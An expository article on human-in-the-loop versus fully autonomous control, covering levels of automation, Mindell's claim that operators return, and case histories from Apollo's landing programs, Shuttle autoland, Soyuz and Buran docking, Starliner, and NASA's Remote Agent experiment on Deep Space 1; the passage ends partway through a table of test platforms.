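# Human-in-the-loop versus fully autonomous control: why human operators return when automated systems leave the laboratory

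## What human-in-the-loop control means, and the claim that operators return

Under human-in-the-loop control, an automated system needs a person's input before it acts or continues. Under full autonomy, nobody monitors the machine, helps it or waits on call while the task runs, although people may have set the goal beforehand. Most working machines fall between these extremes. Engineers intended many of them to run alone, and sometimes tested them that way, but the machines acquired operators, supervisors or remote helpers once in service. People disagree about why this happens and whether it will continue as machines improve.

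The term "loop" comes from control engineering, and a thermostat is a simple example. A thermometer measures the air temperature in a room, and a controller compares the reading with a set temperature, say 20 degrees. If the air is colder, the controller switches on the heater. The air warms, the thermometer registers the change, and the controller switches the heater off again. The Australian National University's page *Control perspectives* lists the working parts as sensing, computation and actuation (the heater is the actuator). A control course at the University of Illinois adds the plant, which is the thing being controlled (here, the room). The system is a loop because the result of each action shows up in the next measurement. A heater on a timer has no loop, since it runs from six to eight whatever the room's temperature. Engineers call the timer open-loop control and the thermostat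 closed-loop or feedback control.

A person can be in, on or out of the control loop. Suppose a controller runs the heater in a tenant's home. The tenant is in the loop if the controller has to wait for their approval before it lights the heater. The tenant is on the loop if the controller runs the heater by itself while they watch the dial and can override it. If the tenant goes on holiday and nobody else can see the dial or reach the switch, the human is out of the loop.

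In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) traces the vocabulary of human-in-the-loop control to a 1965 review for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty sorted control systems into closed loops with a human inside and closed loops without one. The term "on the loop" came later, and military writers use it often. The same arrangement can get different labels, depending on how the process is defined. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates a car to keep its distance from the car ahead. The driver, who steers and switches the system on and off, is in the loop if the process is driving, but on the loop if the process is only keeping speed and distance.

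A British training card, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, makes the same point with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds a target on the aircraft's radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, picks up the target with its own radar and computes the intercept. A human is therefore in the loop only for the launch. DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense should stop using the phrase to judge AI systems and ask about "meaningful human control" instead. That seems too drastic outside weapons law. The phrase works well enough if whoever uses it specifies which process and period it covers.

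### One vehicle, four kinds of control

Several named arrangements fall between the thermostat's owner and the absent tenant. Undersea vehicles illustrate them well because a single vehicle can operate under all of them. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT who spent years building and operating such vehicles at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, describes "hybrid" craft there that are sometimes remotely controlled and sometimes autonomous. Suppose one of these is surveying a wreck.

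In teleoperation, a pilot on the ship controls the vehicle's movements directly, using a joystick, a cable and a video picture. Jason, the tethered vehicle Mindell worked on, was close to this. It carried little computing power, and even when it held a constant depth automatically, the computer running the feedback loop was usually on the ship.

In supervisory control, the pilot gives goals and corrections, and a computer runs the fast feedback loop. For example, the pilot might order the vehicle to hold a given depth and follow a given line, then change the order when something interesting appears. The computer makes the many small thruster adjustments needed to carry out the order. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as ones with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

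Remote assistance requires less of the person. The vehicle runs the survey until its software detects an echo that it cannot classify. This is an exception, a situation that the automation cannot resolve within its rules or confidence limits. The vehicle hovers and transmits a picture. Someone on the ship replies that the object is wreckage and suggests going round to the left, and the vehicle's software steers. Hovering is a safe stop, a state that the machine can enter by itself and wait in with little harm. Where a safe stop exists, one person can look after several machines. Engineers call the number of machines per operator the fan-out.

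Under full autonomy, the ship's crew load a set of track lines, put the vehicle over the side and go about other work. They have no link to the vehicle, which comes back a day or two later. This works only if the dive stays within the vehicle's operating conditions, meaning the depths, currents, terrain and tasks it was designed and approved for.

### Ten levels, and then four scales

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes the division of work between person and computer on a ten-step scale. The table follows the most widely circulated version, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

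| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action unaided |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time |
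| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for that |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

Up to level 5, the person is in the loop, because nothing happens until the person chooses or approves. Level 6 puts the person on the loop, with a limited time to veto an action. The veto is useful only if that time is long enough to make a decision, as thirty seconds is and half a second is not. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action after it has happened and can at best prevent the next one.

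However, a buyer or regulator would learn very little from a single overall level when a system automates some tasks more than others. Parasuraman and his colleagues divide the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The vehicle at the wreck might collect sonar data without human help (level 10 for acquisition), flag a few echoes for review (level 3 for analysis), leave the choice of target to a scientist (level 1 for decision), and then steer to the target by itself.

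Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more basic objection that a single scale treats every increase in automation as a loss of human control. He puts the two on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both, as would a vehicle that holds its depth unaided but gives the pilot control immediately. He also quotes Sheridan's remark, from 2000, that readers had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Readers still take them seriously. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used the same ten levels to sort data-analysis software in which a person and an automated assistant share the work. It found only five of the levels, the highest being software that acts and then informs the user.

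### Mindell's claim

Mindell argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), and in the talks and interviews around it, that human operators return when automated systems leave the laboratory. He drew on extreme environments such as the deep sea, space and the air war over Iraq and Afghanistan, where people had relied on robots for decades because they often could not go themselves. In MIT News' *Robots and us*, he says that full autonomy may be a useful idea for guiding research, but that once systems reach the real world "that's not the direction they head". He told IEEE Spectrum that the book has 30 to 40 examples and that "in every one, autonomy gets tempered by human judgment and experience". In his favourite example, the engineers of the Apollo computer pictured an interface with two buttons, one for going to the Moon and one for coming home.

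His undersea example shows more of why operators return. James Kinsey, an engineer at Woods Hole, wanted his vehicles to trace plumes from hydrothermal vents (hot springs on the sea floor) back to their source by themselves, using probabilistic models of how the plumes spread. He came to think that this was the wrong sort of autonomy. The models relied on assumptions that might not hold at a new site, and the vehicle lacked context that people on the ship had. The vehicle was also hard to monitor. When it suddenly turned south-west, nobody could tell whether it had found something or broken down, and people want to know where an expensive vehicle is. The problem was partly what the vehicle could do and partly how much people could know about what it was doing.

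A cargo helicopter that Mindell helped build for the US Office of Naval Research also ended up with a human in the loop, though by a different route. It could scan the ground and choose its own landing zone. But the marines who would receive the supplies, veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, told the team that the idea of a ten-ton unmanned Black Hawk coming at them at 100 knots was terrifying. So the designers gave the marine on the ground, a non-pilot who would have fifteen minutes' training, a few commands: go away, abort, circle, choose another zone. The marine had about a minute to settle the landing zone with the aircraft. The helicopter flew successfully in a 2014 trial.

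Mindell blames three myths for engineers and journalists continuing to expect otherwise. One of them, the myth of linear progress, holds that technology moves from people on the spot, to people at a distance, to no people. He counters it with the Woods Hole family tree of vehicles, which runs from the crewed submersible Alvin through the remotely operated Jason to many autonomous craft, and then to hybrids that switch between modes. Since an upgrade, Alvin has also run software first written for autonomous vehicles. This is good evidence against a fixed sequence, but it doesn't show whether the total amount of human work per dive has been falling.

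The myth of replacement is the belief that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell answers that automation usually changes the task, often makes it more complex, and adds to the workload or moves it to somebody else. Parasuraman and his co-authors, who are human-factors researchers, also start from the observation that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

The third myth he describes is full autonomy, the idea that robots can operate entirely on their own. He says one can always find "the wrapper of human control" that makes any apparently autonomous system useful. This claim is much stronger than the other two, and it creates problems for his argument later.

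Mindell proposes the "perfect five" in place of level 10. The name comes from the middle of Sheridan's scale, but he uses it for a system that its user can move up and down the scale, turning functions on and off as the situation changes, and whose behaviour the user can follow. This differs from level 5 in the strict sense, where the computer waits for approval. He considers such a system harder to build than full autonomy, and says that the most automated machine is often not the most advanced one. Mindell thinks systems end up at the perfect five, and he also recommends that engineers aim for it. He could be right about where systems end up but wrong in his recommendation, for instance if people come back mainly because the software is still poor or because a regulator insists.

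### What the returning person does

"The operator came back" can mean at least four things. A backup on board, such as an airline pilot, can take the controls at once. Mindell says in MIT News that pilots also make constant small corrections and catch other people's mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers. A remote helper handles exceptions from elsewhere, which requires a working link and a machine that can pause until the helper responds. A planner of goals, such as the chief scientist on an expedition, decides what is worth doing next and may never touch a control. An answerable party is the person whom a court, regulator or commander will hold responsible. British policy, as quoted in the training card, keeps weapons under human control partly to guarantee "accountability for weapons usage".

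One person often fills several of these roles, as an airline captain does, but the distinction matters because better machines affect the roles differently. More capable software gives the backup and the remote helper less to do. The planner has as much work as before, or more, because a fleet that can do more requires more decisions about what to do. The answerable party may stay even if the machine never fails, so that person's presence isn't evidence that the machine needs help.

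The cases differ in their histories as well as in the roles people play. In some, people left and came back. Mindell reports that some airlines are backing away from automatic landing and towards head-up displays, which project a flight path onto the pilot's view of the runway so that the pilot can fly it by hand. These airlines had the automatic function and chose to put a person back in control. In the case of the marine under the cargo helicopter, nobody returned, because no service had ever run that aircraft without people on the ground having a say. Its designers had expected to leave a person out, then found that they could not. A failed forecast like this mostly shows that engineers misjudged the job. A reversal after real use is stronger evidence, because someone tried the machine without the person and went to the trouble of changing back.

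### What would count against it

Whether the claim that operators return tells us anything depends on what "in the loop" covers. Mindell says that a machine entirely independent of human direction would be useless, and that programming puts human intentions into software that runs later. Both remarks are reasonable, but if writing the program or choosing the destination puts a person in the loop, then every useful machine has a human in the loop, even a heater in an empty flat, and the claim that people return is true by definition. Heather Roff, who worked on the definition of meaningful human control, made a similar objection about weapons in an article from the Future of Life Institute. She said that humans will always decide to use such systems, but that thinking of those humans as in a loop pushes the difficulties of autonomy aside.

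This is why a definition of full autonomy should let people set the goal beforehand. By that definition, fully autonomous machines exist. Mindell himself names one, the landmine, and he told IEEE Spectrum that he expected driverless vehicles in places where little changes, such as college campuses and military bases. He can defend only the narrower claim that systems put into service where lives are at stake end up with human interventions in them, which is roughly what he said when a listener at Google pressed him. He called this an empirical argument from some fifty years of cases and said that in twenty years it could prove wrong.

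In that form, the claim would be false if a system worked for years among members of the public, outside a specially controlled site and with lives at stake, and had no backup on board, no remote helper and nobody on call. A planner who only picks the destination would not count as an operator, nor would an owner who is liable for damage, because even a thermostat has someone who sets its target and an owner who is liable. The claim could also fail more slowly. Operators might appear in a system's first years and then become fewer, with fewer interventions per machine and a rising fan-out, until the service no longer needed any of them. Their return would then be a temporary stage in the introduction of new machines, whereas Mindell's claim requires it to last.

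Mindell's 30 to 40 examples are not enough to settle which of these possibilities is right. They come largely from exploration, spaceflight, aviation and war, where the machines are expensive, the surroundings are unfamiliar and people nearly always want to change the plan partway through. He extended the pattern to ordinary cars, which are cheaper, far more numerous and mostly repeat the same trips. Examples collected this way would also tend to omit systems that operators left quietly, and without some count of those, nobody can tell how often operators return.

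## Apollo and the Space Shuttle: automatic landings that crews did not use

Apollo is the case Mindell discusses most often, and it is unusually well documented. In a talk on VoiceTube, he contrasts the two-button interface that the engineers first imagined with the "very rich" one that the astronauts got. A 1963 cartoon from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed Apollo's guidance system, better illustrates what the engineers had in mind. One half shows the crew working frantically without automation. In the other half, they sleep, smoke cigars and play cards, with only an abort button to watch.

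Sim, Cummings and Smith (2008), in *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions*, report that engineers at first believed they could build a fully automated cockpit, and that the astronauts fought for more control. But the people who drew fully automated and fully manual cockpits as jokes were probably already planning something in between. A history lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes the design of the real cockpit as a search for that middle ground.

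The computer's interface looked like a large calculator. The astronauts typed numbered "verbs" and "nouns" on a keyboard and read the answer from three rows of five digits. A verb specified an action and a noun specified the data for it. Verb 06 with noun 60, for example, brought up forward speed, rate of descent and altitude. The display showed no decimal points, so the crew had to remember where they belonged.

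This interface came about partly by accident. At an engineers' reunion transcribed in the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *AGC* (2001), Ramon Alonso recalled that another group was responsible for the displays and wanted a cathode-ray tube. Visitors kept coming to see the computer, so he and his colleagues put up three rows of numbers to show them that it worked. Nobody found anything better that would fit the space, and the temporary display flew to the Moon. The astronauts had wanted dials, but they had the largest say in which three numbers appeared during each phase of flight.

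### The descent, program by program

Two astronauts rode the lunar module down from orbit. The commander stood at the left-hand window and had the controls. The lunar module pilot, who did not fly it despite his title, stood on the right, worked the keyboard and read out numbers. The landing software consisted of numbered programs. Ragsdale (2019), who worked on the crews' training simulator from 1967, describes five of them in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*.

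Program 63 (P63), the braking phase, began at about 50,000 feet, with the module moving at 5,560 feet per second (1,700 metres per second) and its engine pointing forward to slow it down. The computer controlled the direction and strength of the thrust for more than eight minutes, but people still had to approve certain steps. The display flashed to request permission just before ignition. Eyles (2004), who wrote much of the landing code, says in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* that the software could not use the landing radar's readings until the crew and the ground agreed. On Apollo 11 the radar and computer altitudes differed by some 2,900 feet, an error within the expected range, and Mission Control told the crew to accept the radar data.

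P64, the approach phase, began at around 7,300 feet. The module tipped forward so that the commander could see the ground ahead. The computer displayed an angle, and when he looked past the matching mark on a scale etched on his window, he saw the spot where the module would land. If he didn't like the spot, he could tilt his joystick to move the target, and the computer would steer for the new one.

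This feature used extra fuel. According to Klumpp's *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance* (1971), the approach phase gave up efficiency so that the crew could see the landing site and change it. Klumpp designed the guidance equations, and Mindell's *Digital Apollo* draws on his 1966 report, *A Manually Retargeted Automatic Descent and Landing System for LEM* (LEM was an early name for the lunar module). So three years before the first landing, the designers expected the computer to fly and a person to choose the landing site.

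P65 would have completed the landing automatically. Starting about 100 feet above the target, it would have cancelled any forward or sideways drift and lowered the module at three feet per second until it touched the ground. In P66, the commander set the module's attitude (its tilt) and rate of descent, while the computer ran the engine. In P67, the commander also controlled the throttle. Simulations before Apollo 11 showed that P67 was too much work for one pilot, and NASA abandoned it.

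All six landings used P66. Commanders usually selected it at around 500 feet, well before P65 would have started. NASA later deleted P65 and P67 because nobody used them and the programmers needed the memory.

The automatic touchdown did not entirely disappear with P65, however. In the version Klumpp describes, P66 started automatically at about 100 feet if the commander had not already selected it, and it cancelled the drift without his help. If he left the controls alone, the craft would presumably still have come straight down, but P66 controlled only speed, so it would not have steered towards a particular spot. Writing two years after Armstrong landed in the manual mode, Klumpp calls automatic guidance the "primary" mode for the descent.

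### What the computer did while Armstrong flew

The computer did most of the flying in P66, although people often call the program manual. The commander used the joystick to set a rate of rotation, and the autopilot chose which of the sixteen small thrusters to fire. When he let go, the autopilot held the new attitude, checking it ten times a second. He moved across the ground by tilting the module, which pointed some of the engine's thrust sideways.

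With his left hand he worked a switch that changed the rate of descent by one foot per second with each click. The computer constantly adjusted the throttle to hold the rate he had chosen, because a tilted engine holds up less weight and the module grew lighter as it burned fuel. He therefore had supervisory control of his height. He controlled horizontal movement more directly, though his commands still went through the autopilot to the thrusters.

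Eppler (2019), in *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo*, lists both "the flight crew did all the flying" and "the flight crew did none of the flying" as misconceptions. He also describes a mode in which the hand controllers fired the thrusters directly, without a computer. Ragsdale says nobody used this mode for landing.

Apollo 11's computer raised alarms during the landing but kept steering, although a popular story has Neil Armstrong switching off a failing computer and landing by hand. An electrical mismatch in the connection to the rendezvous radar, which the crew would need only for the trip back up, sent the computer a stream of meaningless pulses. Counting them took about 13 per cent of its time, when it had roughly 10 per cent to spare, so it repeatedly ran out of room for new jobs and restarted. Each time, it dropped the less important work and resumed the guidance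 from the last saved point. Mission Control said "go" after every alarm.

Armstrong took over attitude control at about 650 feet because the module was heading for ground strewn with big rocks, just short of a large crater, and he decided he couldn't stop before the rocks. He flew on across them, clicked the descent switch at 430 feet to enter P66, and landed a little over two minutes later. There were no more alarms, because P66 gave the computer less to calculate. This coincidence may have encouraged the mistaken story that he took over because of the alarms. I-Connect007's *Behind the Scenes of the Apollo Mission at MIT* says that partial manual control had always been part of the plan and that the computer "remained in ultimate control".

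The alarms also distracted the crew. Armstrong said afterwards that he and Buzz Aldrin had spent the approach looking at the instruments when they would normally have been studying the ground. A fault in the automation was therefore part of the reason the pilot had to rescue the landing so late.

His own flying also depended on the software more than he could have known. Eyles had programmed the throttle to allow for an engine delay of 0.2 seconds, rather than the 0.3 given in the official document. The engine had since been improved, and its real delay was about 0.075 seconds. Because of this mismatch, the throttle swung up and down during the landing and was barely stable. Klumpp later calculated that it would have been unstable with the official figure. Eyles concludes that the crew would then have had to abort, and he invites an independent check.

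### Why no commander let it land

The most obvious explanation for why crews did not use automatic landing is that they could see craters and boulders that the guidance system could not detect. Apollo 11 supports this explanation well. Before the descent, Armstrong had test-fired his thrusters while the program that measured changes in speed was not running. Ragsdale thinks that these small pushes put the module about four miles beyond its target, and that Armstrong would probably have crashed if he had stayed in P65, the automatic landing program.

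Navigation improved after that. Apollo 12 landed within easy walking distance of Surveyor 3, an unmanned probe that had been on the Moon since 1967, and its commander seemed surprised to see the target crater straight ahead. He still took over from the computer, as did every commander who landed after him. The last few hundred feet remained dangerous because the computer could not detect boulders at the site.

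This explains why a person should choose the landing spot, but P64 already let the pilot do that without flying the module. Armstrong had said before the flight that he did not plan to use the feature. Human eyes were also unreliable close to the ground. The exhaust blew out a sheet of dust that distorted Armstrong's sense of his drift, and the module touched down sliding forward and to the right at about three feet per second. Klumpp thought that nobody could descend vertically by eye in such dust. Apollo 12 almost backed into a crater, and Apollo 15 came to rest across the rim of one, which tilted the module and damaged its engine bell. The case for relying on the pilot's eyes is strong from 500 feet down to perhaps 100, but below that the case for the automatic system is stronger.

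Some people prefer a less flattering explanation, that the pilots were defending their profession. In Mindell's account, test pilots and astronauts did not want to be "spam in a can". The astronauts disliked typing, which they thought of as office work, and asked for wires running directly from the stick to the thrusters. They were also convinced, wrongly, that they could fly the Saturn V rocket by hand off the pad.

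The same astronauts asked for more automation when a job was dull. Smithsonian magazine's *The Astronaut Question* reports that the crew of Apollo 8 wanted to automate the slow roll that kept the spacecraft from overheating, so that all three could sleep at once. Michael Collins, who stayed in orbit during Apollo 11, complained about having to key in hundreds of digits without a mistake.

John Young, who would land Apollo 16, asked for the computer to show him, while he flew in P66, where the module would come to a hover if he handed attitude control back at that moment. Eyles and his colleagues built this, and it worked well in the simulator. Young wanted to be able to hand over and take back control as he chose, which is close to what Mindell means by the perfect five. A pilot who simply wanted to keep the computer out of his job would not have asked for this. Professional pride also can't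 explain why people kept control of craft with no pilots aboard, such as Deep Space 1, which NASA's Remote Agent software ran briefly in 1999.

A third possible explanation, managers' distrust of untried modes, doesn't explain why commanders passed over P65, which was already on board and which no manager seems to have forbidden. The software control board was certainly cautious. So few missions remained that it wanted no major changes to the landing code, and it turned down several improvements, including Young's display, which would have made it easier to give control back to the computer.

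The view from the window mostly explains why Apollo crews took over from the automatic system, and their preferences as pilots explain why they flew the module themselves instead of moving the automatic system's landing target. All six landings used P66, the semi-manual mode. Nobody knows how well P65, the fully automatic mode, would have done, because no crew landed with it.

Apollo is also weaker evidence that operators return than it first appears, because no crew tried an automatic touchdown and then went back to landing by hand. A forecast some engineers made early in the programme proved wrong well before anyone flew.

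### The Shuttle's autoland

The Space Shuttle comes closer to a real reversal. It returned from orbit as a glider, with only one attempt at the runway, and its designers gave it a complete automatic landing system. In 135 flights, no crew used that system all the way to touchdown.

NASA originally planned to leave the computers in control on the Shuttle's first flight, in 1981, from re-entry until the craft had slowed below the speed of sound. But the Shuttle began to oscillate from side to side during its first big banking turn, at about Mach 20. John Young, the commander, took over to stop the oscillation, flew the remaining turns by hand and let the computers fly in between. On the second flight, Joe Engle flew the whole re-entry himself.

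The third Shuttle flight tested the automatic landing down to about 125 feet. The crew then took over, and the Shuttle went into a severe pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive slightly late and make each swing worse, but it landed safely. On later flights, the commander flew by hand from the final turn towards the runway, by which point the Shuttle was flying slower than sound.

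Sim and colleagues write that the automatic landing system had "never been flight tested", because NASA had only a few Shuttles and judged the risk too high. Ragsdale's account of the third flight contradicts this, unless a test has to continue all the way to the ground. On that flight, the automatic system flew the approach down to 125 feet, and the trouble started when a person took the controls seconds before landing. An engineer could conclude either that the pilot should take over much earlier, to get a feel for the craft, or that the pilot should not take over at all. NASA chose the earlier takeover, and after that it had no way of learning whether leaving the landing to the automatic system would have worked.

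Flying the Shuttle "by hand" also relied on the flight computers, which filtered the pilot's stick movements to prevent more oscillations. Needles on his instruments showed the difference between the Shuttle's attitude and the one the guidance system commanded, and he flew to centre them. The automatic system still worked out the path, and the pilot followed it but could refuse to if it looked wrong.

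Training pilots to land the Shuttle by hand cost millions of dollars a year. Each pilot made about 600 practice landings in a modified business jet before a first spaceflight, and commanders usually made several thousand. Sim and her colleagues point out that the jet flights also taught pilots to deal with emergencies, including failures of the automation. If the automatic landing might fail, somebody on board has to be able to land, and a person who never lands gradually loses the skill. That argument is sound as long as the automation is unreliable, but NASA could not find out how reliable it was without using it in flight.

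The managers' caution explains more about the Shuttle than about Apollo. The crater explanation doesn't apply to the Shuttle, since a runway has no hidden boulders. Professional attachment probably had some influence too. The Shuttle's pilots felt that automatic landing would leave them less aware of what the craft was doing. Sim and her colleagues compare this with the American armed forces of the time. The Army landed its Shadow drones automatically, while the Air Force required human pilots to land its Predators, which flew similar missions and had an automatic landing system. The machines were similar, so they can't fully explain the opposite choices, and the Air Force is run largely by pilots.

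### Craft that dock and land themselves

Soviet and later Russian designers automated routine flying. The Soyuz capsule, which carries crews to the International Space Station, finds the station with a radar system called Kurs. Kurs works most of the time, and when it does, the capsule can go from launch to docking without anyone on board touching the controls. If it fails, the crew can dock by hand. Kurs has also guided uncrewed Progress cargo ships, which probably helped because each cargo flight let engineers test the system again with no lives at stake.

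The contrast with the Americans is smaller than it sounds. Ascent to orbit was automatic on both sides. According to Smithsonian magazine, the crew on a normal Shuttle flight worked the controls only for the last half-mile before docking and the last ten miles before landing. The two sides differed in who performed the last and most delicate part when nothing had gone wrong.

Buran, the Soviet counterpart to the Shuttle, shows that this last part was within reach of 1980s technology. On 15 November 1988 it orbited the Earth twice without a crew and landed automatically on a runway at the Baikonur launch site. It never flew in space again, and one success can't establish that a system is safe enough for a crew. But the landing does rule out the idea that American pilots landed the Shuttle because no computer could. Buran's designers could also test automatic landing without a crew, an option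 NASA lacked. Every Shuttle flight to orbit carried a crew, so any trial of its automatic landing would have risked the people on board as well as one of a handful of craft.

More recent American capsules follow the Soviet pattern. SpaceX's Dragon docks with the station automatically. On its first crewed flight, in 2020, the two astronauts flew it by hand for a while to test the controls and then let the computer finish the docking.

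Boeing similarly planned for computers to do all the flying on routine missions of the capsule it later named Starliner. But Starliner needed its commander, Butch Wilmore, as a backup pilot on its first crewed flight, in June 2024. Several thrusters stopped working as it approached the station, and Wilmore flew it by hand while engineers on the ground tried to restore them. They recovered most of the thrusters, and Starliner then docked automatically. NASA did not trust the thrusters enough to bring the crew home in it, but let it return empty that September and land automatically.

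NASA planned for the astronauts on Artemis II, the first crewed flight of its Orion capsule, to fly the capsule by hand near the rocket's spent upper stage. They were to approach the stage and move around it so that NASA could learn how the capsule handled before a later crew might have to dock one manually. The exercise was meant to test manual control as a backup, and it doesn't suggest that NASA wants pilots to do the routine flying.

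A new crewed Moon landing would again require a choice between automatic landing (P65 on Apollo) and piloted landing (P66), but with much better sensors. Sim and her colleagues found that engineers disagreed about how to control the lander NASA was then planning. Some wanted a pilot to fly the final phase, as on Apollo, because they thought a person would be better at finding level ground. Others thought an automatic system with modern sensors could fly it while the crew supervised. Both sides relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

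NASA designed a system called Autonomous Landing and Hazard Avoidance Technology to map the ground with lasers during the descent and circle patches that were level and free of boulders. The astronauts would choose one of the circles or overrule the system, and another laser would measure the craft's drift despite dust. Erik Bailey of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory told Smithsonian magazine that the system "doesn't take humans out of the loop". The commander could still take manual control, but would no longer need it to avoid a boulder. He could pick the spot, as in P64, and let the computer land there, as P65 was built to do.

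## Deep Space 1 and the limits of testing

NASA could not learn how reliable the Shuttle's automatic landing was without risking a crew. It had more freedom with Deep Space 1, a small uncrewed probe launched in October 1998 to try out twelve new technologies. One of these was Remote Agent, a program that could plan the probe's activities, carry them out and repair some faults without help from the ground. It took control in May 1999, but in less than a day it was stopped by a programming error that had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth.

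Ground controllers usually run a probe by sending it a list of commands with exact times, such as turning a thruster on at one moment and off two seconds later. They check every list against the craft's operating rules. With Remote Agent, they could send goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the flight needed only two goals: spend an hour a day working out the probe's position, and run the ion engine for at most twelve hours.

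### How a goal became a command

Remote Agent consisted mainly of a planner, an executive and a fault-diagnosis module called Livingstone. All three relied on models of the spacecraft, which described what each part did and which activities could not happen together. In the planner's model, for example, the spacecraft could not take pictures while the engine was thrusting, and thrusting required 2,416 watts.

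The probe found its position by photographing asteroids whose orbits were known. The planner's model specified that working out the position required these pictures. When given that goal, the planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software and scheduled a task to photograph them. The camera had to point at each asteroid, so the planner added a turn wherever the probe would be facing the wrong way. If two tasks clashed, it went back and tried another arrangement. A complete plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

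The executive then broke each task into commands, sent them to the ordinary flight software and checked the results. During the photography task, it had to keep the camera on for a series of pictures. If the camera went off, the executive would try to turn it on again.

Livingstone compared the sensor readings with those its model predicted. If the executive switched the camera on but the sensor on the switch still read "off", either the switch or the sensor could be broken. If another sensor showed current flowing to the camera, a broken switch sensor was the more likely explanation. Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of faults that fitted all the readings, then suggested the easiest repair, which might just be sending the command again. If every repair failed, the executive dropped the plan and put the craft in a standby state, and the planner made a new plan that didn't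 use the broken part.

Controllers didn't have to use all of this. They could send the executive single commands or a plan they had made on the ground, and move to onboard planning later. This flexibility is close to Mindell's "perfect five", and the engineers needed it within a day.

### From a whole mission to two days

Remote Agent lost most of its role before it flew. Freed and colleagues (2005), in *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, say that NASA originally intended it to control the probe for the whole mission. But in March 1997 the project overhauled its flight software, using the software of Mars Pathfinder, a lander then on its way to Mars, as the new basis. Remote Agent became an experiment lasting at most six days, during a quiet part of the flight and with control over only some of the probe's systems. (Freed and colleagues put the period at two weeks, but the six-day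 figure comes from the team that ran the experiment.)

The team planned a twelve-hour run to build confidence, in which the software would follow a plan made on the ground and not use the engine. The six-day run would follow, with onboard planning and about four days of thrusting. In March 1999, two months before the experiment, the project added new restrictions. It didn't want Remote Agent to switch the camera off after each use, because of possible thermal effects, and it limited thrusting to twelve hours to keep the probe on course for an asteroid in July. The team compressed the six-day run into two days.

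Then, on 6 May, an unrelated fault put the probe into its safe mode. Recovery took about a week, and the project took back another week to prepare for the asteroid. That left only one of the three weeks set aside for Remote Agent, so the project skipped the twelve-hour run and went straight to the two-day one. Bernard and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the project had come to trust the software. The shortage of time seems at least as good an explanation. The project also kept the ability to shut Remote Agent down with a single command, sent from the ground or by the probe's ordinary fault protection.

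### The week of 17 May

Remote Agent took over at about 11 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May. Its planner soon worried the engineers because it was searching for a plan differently than it had in the rehearsal a day earlier. They found that the probe and the test bench had different asteroid files, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem from the one they had tested. It produced a valid plan. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort was a "surprising mirror" of their critics' objections to autonomy.

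The team also simulated a fault by feeding the software false readings that showed the camera stuck on. The executive tried several times to turn the camera off, and the planner then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power. The probe turned towards its asteroids, took the pictures and started its ion engine.

At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the engineers realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off on schedule. The executive had stopped issuing commands, although the spacecraft was healthy. Rayman (1999) writes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the operations team sent several commands to examine the software before doing anything that might disturb the evidence. The team stopped the experiment late that afternoon. A back-up command that Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine then turned the engine off.

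JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives the software much of the credit for diagnosing its own fault. Remote Agent supplied useful records, but people on the ground had to request more information, find the mistake in the code and decide what to do next. They had plenty of time because the probe was safe, even though a radio signal took more than 13 minutes to make the round trip.

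The engineers found the mistake that same Tuesday and wrote a correction. They also designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30 per cent of objectives, and tested it overnight. The project accepted the new run but refused the correction, because nobody had tested it enough and new code seemed riskier than a known error that had appeared once.

The second run, on Friday 21 May, also had a problem. A message about the ion engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, which then had the wrong state on record. The loss was harmless, but the team had still not explained it by the following February. Remote Agent went on to handle simulated faults in an electronics unit, a sensor and a thruster, and it met all its remaining objectives.

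The experiment met 100 per cent of its objectives, but these were a list of abilities for the software to demonstrate, such as making a new plan after a failure or rejecting a low-priority goal that it had no time for. Software could do each of these things once and still be unreliable, so the result was weaker than it sounds. The experiment did show that onboard planning could work in flight, which was its purpose.

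### Why 3,000 runs missed the error

The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns using a processor. Threads often have to wait for each other. When thread A needs a result from thread B, it checks whether the result has arrived. If it hasn't, A sleeps until a signal from B wakes it.

This fails if the processor switches to B after A has checked but before A has gone to sleep. B sends its signal while A is still awake, so the signal has no effect. When A runs again, it goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already been sent. If B then needs something from A, each waits for the other and neither can continue. Programmers call this a deadlock and the underlying weakness a race condition, because the outcome depends on which thread acts first. The usual fix is a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. Here it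 would make checking and going to sleep a single step. The executive's code lacked a critical section at the point where it stopped.

An error like this may stay hidden for years if the timing that triggers it is rare. Bernard and colleagues' records also suggest that few of the ground tests came close to flight conditions.

| Test platform | Equipment | Speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstations | Remote Agent team's simulators | Up to 35 times real time | 269 planner tests, repeated for six releases |
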